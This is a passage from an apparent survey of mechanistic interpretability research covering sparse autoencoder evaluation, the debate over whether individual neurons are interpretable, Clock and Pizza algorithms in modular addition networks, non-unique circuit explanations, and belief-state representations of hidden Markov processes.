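Early results were encouraging. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer and had a person rate how interpretable the SAE's features and the transformer's neurons were, on a scale up to 14. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model.

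### Linking features into circuits

A list of features does not explain how the network gets from one to the next. Attribution graphs are meant to supply the links. They usually rely on transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP block's output from its input, so that sparse features stand in for the block's own neurons. Researchers run a prompt and hold the attention weights fixed at the values they took. The direct effect of one feature on a later one at the same position is then a simple product:

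effect = z_s (d_s · e_t)

Here z_s is the activation of the source feature, d_s is the direction it writes to the residual stream, and e_t is the direction the target feature reads. If z_s is 2 and the two directions have a dot product of 0.5, the source adds 1 to the target's input. Similar terms cover the paths through attention. The largest effects become the arrows of a graph from the words of the prompt to the predicted next word.

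Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a graph for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with the request for a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They needed this intervention to test the graph because it describes the transcoders, and the original MLP blocks might work differently. Even a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person several hours to analyse with this method.

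### Known features and random baselines

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so it is hard to check whether an SAE has found them. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by making artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features. They counted a true direction as recovered if a learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

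When all 3,200 features were equally common, the BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of them, although it explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, but the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. Whether an SAE found the features therefore depended on a design choice as small as limiting the number of active features per input instead of per batch. When Korznikov and colleagues made some features much more common than others, as they are in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

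The features in this experiment activated independently. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the correlations between features in real networks would make the problem harder.

They also compared fully trained SAEs on real language models with versions whose training was restricted. In one version, the decoder directions stayed fixed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder stayed random and only the thresholds and decoder were trained. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

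| Test on Gemma-2-2B | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of labels (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detecting a concept from one feature (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact at a time (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

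The editing test swaps features to change one fact about something, such as which country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts, such as the language Parisians speak, stay the same.

Training can still move a direction in the soft-frozen SAE from almost no cosine similarity with a true feature to about 0.6. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, but a unit vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. The fully random decoder did clearly worse than the trained SAE at reconstruction and editing. It matched the trained SAE at detecting concepts, but with 73,728 features to choose from, one is likely to correlate with almost any concept by chance. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the tests than against SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues describe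 their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers, then trained SAEs on the activations. A network like this has learned nothing, but in the larger models the features' labels scored about as well as those from the trained models. Scores fell to around chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector.

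A likely reason is that text already has the sparse structure that SAEs are trained to find. Most words are rare, and a random network preserves enough information about which words are present for an SAE to find features such as "the word 'serendipitous'". Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. Features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers of the trained models, but not of the random ones. The SAEs had therefore captured an effect of training that the label scores did not detect.

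### Agreement between runs and between benchmarks

If an SAE finds the network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP block of the language model Llama-3-8B, and only about 30% of the features matched across seeds. The unmatched features could still be real, since each SAE might return a different selection if the network has far more features than the dictionary has entries. In that case, no single SAE gives a complete list, and a researcher who fails to find a feature can't conclude that the network lacks it.

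Most progress on SAEs comes from small design changes, which researchers compare on a set of tests called SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. One test removes the features most closely tied to a category, such as a profession, and checks whether performance drops more for a probe for that category than for probes for other categories. With 50 features removed, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs' scores would have to differ by 0.083 before a single run of each could show that one was better.

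Chanin also tracked the scores during SAE training. With 500 features removed, scores on this test fell as training went on, which would mean untrained SAEs were better than trained ones. A related test, which removes features tied to a misleading cue, had the same fault.

Next, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. On nine of the others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. A ranking based on a single run of each variant would probably have been mostly luck. The most reliable test of concepts measured how well a few features could identify a concept. It used 113 datasets, while the original version used five.

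*Methodological disaster zone* notes that SAEs have also lost to simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts in language models. One partial defense is that baselines such as probes can find only concepts that somebody has already chosen. Another is to expect less of SAEs than people first did. Many people were excited about SAEs because they hoped for an exhaustive list of a model's features, which they could then search for dangerous ones. The results on seeds and rare features count against that plan, but they matter much less to someone who wants a rough clue about what a model is doing and intends to confirm it by intervention.

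### Describing activations in words

Other methods try to describe a whole activation vector in words for one input at a time, rather than label one feature across many inputs. In 2026 Neuronpedia added natural language autoencoders, which encode an activation as text instead of a list of numbers. One model describes the activation, and another tries to rebuild it from the description.

A description can be accurate without coming from the activation. If the describing model can work out the prompt, it can describe what any competent reader would notice about it. A good reconstruction doesn't rule this out, since a restatement of the prompt would also help to rebuild the activation. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, found that a describing model could do well on the usual benchmarks without access to the target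 model's activations. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge rather than the target model's.

The same problem arises when a language model reports on its own neurons. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) calls it causal bypass, because the report can be right without depending on the neuron's activation. One can detect it by changing the activation, keeping the text fixed, and checking whether the report changes. Training on altered activations reduces the bypass, because the text alone no longer predicts the correct report. Even a description that passes this test may report something the network does not use.

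### The case for reading neurons directly

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that most of this machinery was unnecessary. In Cammarata's view, most neurons track one main concept and some related offshoots, so researchers can study them directly. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote the early studies of InceptionV1 that made polysemantic neurons famous.

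The essay starts with the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also excite it, while round shapes suppress it. A 30 October revision of the essay added that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the common element.

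The early studies also described a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata re-examined this circuit, the only published example of its kind that Cammarata knows of, and found that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

Retraining InceptionV1 provided a more direct test. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained it with an updated architecture but the same size and training data, and judged 99–100% of the last layer's neurons to be easily interpretable. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, while neurons in the large versions covered specific ones. This differs from the toy model, in which a network that is short of room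 stores unrelated features together.

Cammarata attributes the remaining odd mixtures to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron builds on what it already detects to respond to new inputs. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy". Later in training it responded to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that fired on "pr", some Bengali text and encoded web addresses. Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both.

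In most current language models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it. Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. In the older model GPT-2 XL, about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started interpreted 1.7% of that model's neurons.

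In Goodfire's follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so its performance depends mostly on strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

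That last figure is somewhat suspect, because it comes from much the same kind of test that the soft-frozen SAE passed with 0.88. Two other results are harder to get by accident. Tigges and colleagues switched neurons off and replaced their activations with values simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

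Other groups have reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features, and traced behaviours to circuits of around 100 neurons. One of these circuits leads from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, the same kind of reasoning that Anthropic had traced with transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features are copies of single neurons. The remaining features varied between training seeds, but they added many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represented.

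Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. It pushes the model towards "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

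### What a clean neuron leaves unexplained

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Mowshowitz points out that the headline jump from 1.7% to 90% compares different models, tools and standards for what counts as interpretable.

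Loose definitions are a serious worry because a determined reader can find a common thread in almost any list. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which is sympathetic to Cammarata, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, then reveals that Italy produces all of them. A real neuron might work like that, but a description found after the fact is weak evidence until it predicts something new, such as a response to Italian ceramic tiles and none to Spanish ones. The simulation results of Tigges and colleagues are therefore better evidence than the audit percentages. They also concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

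InceptionV1 also provides contrary evidence. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the model's early layers, where many neurons detect curves at particular angles. The SAEs split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features and filled gaps in the family of curve detectors. Cammarata's explanation for messy neurons mainly concerns the late layers, so it doesn't obviously apply to these results.

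Individual neurons can be interpretable even when the residual stream is in superposition. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons writing to a residual stream with 1,600 dimensions, or 192 neurons per dimension, so their output directions have to overlap. The toy model describes a narrow space like this one, and the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested were trained on the residual stream. Cammarata's evidence is about the much wider layers inside the MLP blocks. It may well be a reason to prefer neurons to transcoder features when tracing a circuit, but it doesn't provide a way to interpret the residual stream.

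Nanda also objects, Hindustan Times reports, that knowing what each neuron does will not guarantee a complete understanding of the model. A neuron for pointed objects might mean something quite different when it fires with a neuron for socks, and a model with 300,000 neurons has about 45 billion pairs of neurons.

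## Modular addition networks and their competing algorithms

Describing each neuron does not explain how hundreds of them combine to produce an answer. Researchers have come closest to explaining this in full on a very small task, modular addition. Adding modulo 12, for example, means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12. The sum of 10 and 5 is then 3, just as five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock.

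### A network that generalises late

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The model took the two numbers and an equals sign as input and produced a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. It had a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

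The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The networks grokked only with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, or another form of regularisation. With enough training data the delay disappeared, and the losses on seen and unseen pairs fell together.

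### Adding by rotating

Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds numbers by adding angles. It places each number on a circle, at an angle set by a frequency k. For a modulus p, let w = 2πk/p. The network represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), does the same for b, and combines them with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

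It then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)). The correct answer scores highest because its angle, w(a+b−c), is a whole number of turns, where the cosine reaches its maximum of 1.

Take 3 + 6 modulo 7, which is 2. The table shows the scores for three frequencies.

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
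| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. Every frequency gives the correct answer a score of 1, but each gives high scores to different wrong answers, so adding the rows widens the gap to 3.5.

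A single frequency is hardly usable modulo 113, because the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.59.

### The evidence for the algorithm

The waves are visible in the trained network's weights. A Fourier transform breaks any list of 113 numbers into a constant and waves of 56 frequencies. Only six frequencies had appreciable strength in the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input numbers, and later parts of the network made significant use of five.

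The map from neurons to logits also had the predicted form. Its matrix could be described almost entirely by ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explained 93–98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. Of the 512 individual neurons, 433 were well approximated by a short formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency.

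Nanda and colleagues then tested this account by intervening on the network. Replacing the activations of those 433 neurons with values from the formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Keeping only the five frequencies in the logits lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

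The algorithm also helps explain the timing of grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did throughout training with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its answers on the training pairs increasingly depended on the frequencies, although its loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and the loss on unseen pairs suddenly dropped. The jump in accuracy therefore came at the end of a gradual process. These measures use frequencies taken from the finished network, so they do not predict when a new network will grok.

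This unusually complete explanation covers the weights, most individual neurons, the effects of interventions and the course of training. It also took a lot of manual work on a network that performs only one task.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers to add modulo 59 and found that some seemed to use a different algorithm from the one Nanda and colleagues had described. They called the earlier algorithm the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

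Both start by placing a and b on a circle. The Clock then has to multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b. The Pizza only averages the two points, which gives

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The bracket is a direction that depends only on a + b. The factor in front sets the length, and when it is negative it flips the point to the opposite side of the circle. Taking absolute values removes the flip. The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t then doubles the halved angle. ReLU units can build an absolute value easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is also how the subtracting XOR network works. The resulting scores are

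- Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

The Pizza's extra factor makes some sums harder than others. Modulo 7, both 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 equal 2, and with k = 1 the Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza gives it 0.90 for 4 + 5 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, because 3 and 6 lie almost opposite each other and their average falls near the centre of the circle. On the circle for k = 2 they are neighbours, and the score is 0.90. A Pizza network therefore needs several frequencies, so that pairs with a low score at one frequency can have a high score at another.

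Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to distinguish the algorithms. One compares how the logits respond to a small change in a's embedding and to the same change in b's. The Pizza depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so the responses should match. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the value of the other, so the responses generally differ. The average similarity between the responses was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.

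The other measurement, distance irrelevance, is the typical spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means that a − b accounts for nearly all the variation, as the Pizza formula predicts. The Pizza network scored 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the Pizza network to one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

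Attention largely decides which algorithm a network learns. An ordinary attention layer multiplies attention weights, which depend on the input, by information from the input, so it can supply the products that the Clock needs. Zhong and colleagues weakened this ability with a dial α:

attention used = α × learned attention + (1 − α) × uniform attention

At α = 0 every position gets the same weight, and the layer can only add. Low values of α mostly produced the Pizza and high values the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The Clock appeared only at higher values of α in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network strengthens its linear layers, whereas each attention weight remains a single number.

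These two algorithms do not account for all the trained networks. Of the transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6–12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of these networks' algorithms for later work.

### Attempts to unify the algorithms

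Two papers from an overlapping group argue that networks with almost the same design learn more similar algorithms for modular addition than it appears. If such similar networks can learn different algorithms for such a simple task, researchers have little hope of reusing an explanation of one large model on another.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare all these networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. It must be in both the list 3, 10, 17 and so on and the list 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both. A neuron tuned to one frequency similarly narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle.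 These sets are fuzzier than remainder classes, but the overlap of several still picks out one answer.

This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that m random frequencies will, with probability ρ, separate the correct answer from every wrong one by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, a probability of 90% and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough. For a modulus a hundred times larger, nine are. In experiments with many moduli, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

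The comparison is deliberately limited to what the frequencies achieve together. It does not specify whether a network achieves this by multiplying or averaging, so it fits the Clock and Pizza algorithms equally well.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the more specific claim that the Clock does not arise in practice. They looked at the input to each neuron before ReLU, which in these networks is close to

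cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are phases that training sets. If the two phases are equal, this expands to (cos wa + cos wb)cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb)sin φ. It then depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, as in the Pizza, and the inputs form a disc. If the phases are independent, the neurons together preserve both angles, and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

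Across hundreds of networks, the phases were nearly equal whether or not the networks learned attention. In one of Zhong and colleagues' Clock networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation within a frequency's group of neurons, and the points formed a disc. In networks that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, the points formed a torus.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of transformer begin in the same way, but not that their whole computation is the same. The networks that Zhong and colleagues compared still differed greatly in how much their logits depended on a − b. A network can also obtain products without attention. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that neurons that apply ReLU to a sum of two waves with random phases give the correct answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider.

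### Deriving the waves from training

Several theories address why training produces waves rather than a lookup table or neurons that each mix many frequencies. They derive the waves from the task and the training procedure, mostly for a simplified network whose neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU.

Squaring makes the mechanism easy to follow. The square of cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ) includes the product 2cos(wa + φ)cos(wb + ψ), which contains the wave cos(w(a+b) + φ + ψ). If the neuron's output weight for c is cos(wc + φ + ψ), multiplying the wave by this weight gives half of cos(w(a+b−c)), plus terms that depend on the phases and cancel when summed over neurons with different phases.

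Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived these weights from the single principle that the network maximizes its margin. The margin is the gap between the correct logit and the highest incorrect one, on the pair of inputs where that gap is smallest. They proved that in the network with the largest margin for a given size of weights, each neuron uses only one frequency and every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

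The proof uses the fact that a neuron's contribution to the average margin is a sum over frequencies. Each term is the product of three strengths, one for each of the neuron's two sets of input weights and one for its output weights. The size limit applies to the sum of the squares of these strengths. If a neuron whose weights all use one frequency contributes 1, then splitting the weights evenly between two frequencies reduces each strength by a factor of √2 and each product to 0.35. The total is then only 0.71, so a neuron contributes most when it uses a single frequency.

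The theorem assumes squared activations, no biases, at least 4(p − 1) neurons, training on every possible pair, and an unusual measure of weight size that adds the cubes of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. It describes the best possible network as the penalty on weight size shrinks to zero, but does not prove that gradient descent will find it. In experiments with addition modulo 71, training came close to the maximum margin. ReLU networks with an ordinary weight penalty nearly matched the prediction, with about 90% of a typical neuron's strength in one frequency.

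One of the theorem's predictions fails for the original transformer, which used five frequencies instead of the required 56. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and a separate input unit for each number do learn every frequency. They also found that adding another layer or a learned embedding reduces the count to a handful, but they do not know why.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) analyses the training process. All the weights start close to zero, so the neurons contribute almost nothing to the output at first. Each neuron slowly turns towards whatever pattern best matches the remaining error, while the loss hardly changes. Eventually some neurons grow large enough to affect the output, the loss drops sharply, and the other neurons turn towards the error that is left. The loss curve therefore looks like a staircase, much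 like the one in simpler networks that learn their components in sequence.

In this version of modular addition, shifted copies of one fixed pattern represent the numbers. The theory predicts that the network learns the pattern's frequencies from strongest to weakest. In one experiment, with modulus 20 and 18 neurons, the pattern contained three frequencies with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory predicts that the loss starts at 6.56 and falls to 1.56, then 0.31, then zero. The network learned the frequencies in the predicted order.

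These results again assume squared activations and training on every pair. They also assume squared-error loss, a pattern that averages zero, and vanishingly small starting weights. Kunin and colleagues simplify further by letting a whole group of neurons become active at once. They have proved that their staircase matches gradient descent as the starting weights shrink toward zero, but only for a simpler type of linear network.

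If each number has its own input unit, all frequencies are equally strong and the theory does not predict an order. For this case, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) derives that, early in training, the push on a neuron's output weights at each frequency is proportional to the square of that frequency's strength in the input weights. A frequency that starts twice as strong gets four times the push, so small random initial differences can determine which frequency a neuron ends up with.

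The argument extends from addition to other groups. A group is a collection of operations in which any two combine into another and each can be undone, such as the six rotations and flips that leave an equilateral triangle looking the same. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti et al., 2026) analyses two-layer networks that combine a sequence of such operations. Small matrices called irreducible representations replace the sines and cosines, and multiplying them corresponds to combining the operations. The theory covers any finite group and any polynomial activation, but still assumes vanishingly small starting weights. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies only two operations at a time, but with ordinary gradient flow and a separate input unit for each operation.

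### Many explanations of one network

The Clock and the Pizza are rival accounts of different networks, but a single network can also have several explanations that pass the usual tests. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense. They used networks small enough to check every possibility.

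Their main example is an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons. They first listed every subnetwork, ran each one on its own, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for every way to read the neurons in these circuits as logic gates. This requires dividing each neuron's activations into "0" and "1", which can often be done in more than one way. For example, if a neuron's activation equals the number of its inputs that are on, it is an OR gate if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if the cut-off is between 1 and 2.

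They also worked in the other direction, starting with two logical formulas for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They counted a match only if altering one of those steps always changed the network's output exactly as it changed the formula's.

Uniqueness failed in four ways:

- **The circuit:** 85 different subnetworks computed XOR perfectly.
- **The meaning of a circuit:** each had an average of 536 valid readings as logic gates, or 45,543 in total.
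- **The algorithm:** both formulas passed the intervention test.
- **The location of an algorithm:** there were 159 perfect matches between the two formulas and groups of neurons.

The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, possibly because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

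The totals are less alarming than they seem, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they give the same algorithm and differ only in which neurons carry it out. Many of the 85 circuits must also overlap heavily, since the network has only six hidden neurons. But two different formulas both passed a strict intervention test, which is a problem for anyone who treats passing as proof.

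*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined the question in language models. An essay from Goodfire had described an 18-neuron "Lion King" group in Qwen3-32B. Removing the group changed the model's answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba", an intermediate step in the reasoning, while removing random neurons had little effect. Yavuz built groups of 12 neurons in smaller models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

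On questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with values from other capital questions also made almost no difference, because their activations were nearly the same whatever the question. The model depended on these neurons even though they carried nothing specific to Paris or Stockholm, which a comparison with random neurons would not have revealed.

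Yavuz then used two-step questions like the Lion King riddle. Across three models, copying in 12 neuron activations from the question about the first step made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Usually a few of the neurons were enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no shared neurons could each change the preference alone. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the data. Activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the correct answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption.

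### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues describe two responses. The pragmatic one is that an explanation need only predict or control what a network does, in which case several can be equally good. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. The other response is to require more of an explanation, for instance that it account for all of a network's internal states, including those of the parts it leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

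Redundancy explains some of the non-uniqueness. If either of two groups of neurons can change an answer, it is wrong to call one of them "the" circuit, and a correct explanation would mention both. Explanations that assign different algorithms to the same neurons are harder to reconcile, but modular addition suggests that using more criteria helps. A lookup table would also give the right answers, but it would not predict ten directions in the output weights, single-frequency neurons or the effect of removing five frequencies.

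Either the Clock or the Pizza can be used to predict an intact network's outputs, because both give the right answer. The choice between them matters for a damaged network, where their predictions differ. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

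## Hidden Markov processes and the predicted geometry of representations

In modular addition, researchers found waves in trained networks before they had theories that derive them. Computational mechanics, a theory of the limits of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, instead predicts a shape in a network's activations before anyone looks at them. It derives this shape from what an optimal predictor has to keep track of, given the process that generated the training data.

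### Tracking a hidden state

A hidden Markov model generates symbols from a state that observers can't see. For example, a model might have two states, A and B. At each step, the current state emits its own letter with probability 0.8 and the other letter with probability 0.2. The state then stays the same with probability 0.9. Someone predicting the next letter can calculate the probability of each state from the letters so far. This probability distribution is the belief state.

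If the two states start out equally likely and the first letter is "A", the probability that state A emitted it is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. The state may then change, so the probability of being in state A at the next step is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second "A" raises this next-step probability to 0.84, and more "A"s in a row bring it close to 0.87.

| Letters so far | none | A | AA | AB | BA |
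|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of state A | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Probability that the next letter is "A" | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

"AB" and "BA" contain the same letters but lead to different beliefs, so counting letters is not enough. The general update rule is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

where η lists the current beliefs and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities that state i emits symbol x and state j comes next. For the letter "A", the rows of the table are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Even odds give (0.37, 0.13), and dividing by the sum, 0.5, gives (0.74, 0.26).

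Predicting this process is harder than generating it. The generator needs only two states, but the number of different beliefs a predictor can reach grows without limit as the sequence gets longer.

An optimal predictor must also keep track of some information that doesn't affect the next symbol. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Someone who joins partway through and sees "01" knows that the random bit comes next, while someone who sees "10" can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. In both cases, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, and in the second it is 1 three times out of four. A predictor that treated the two cases alike would do worse one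 step later.

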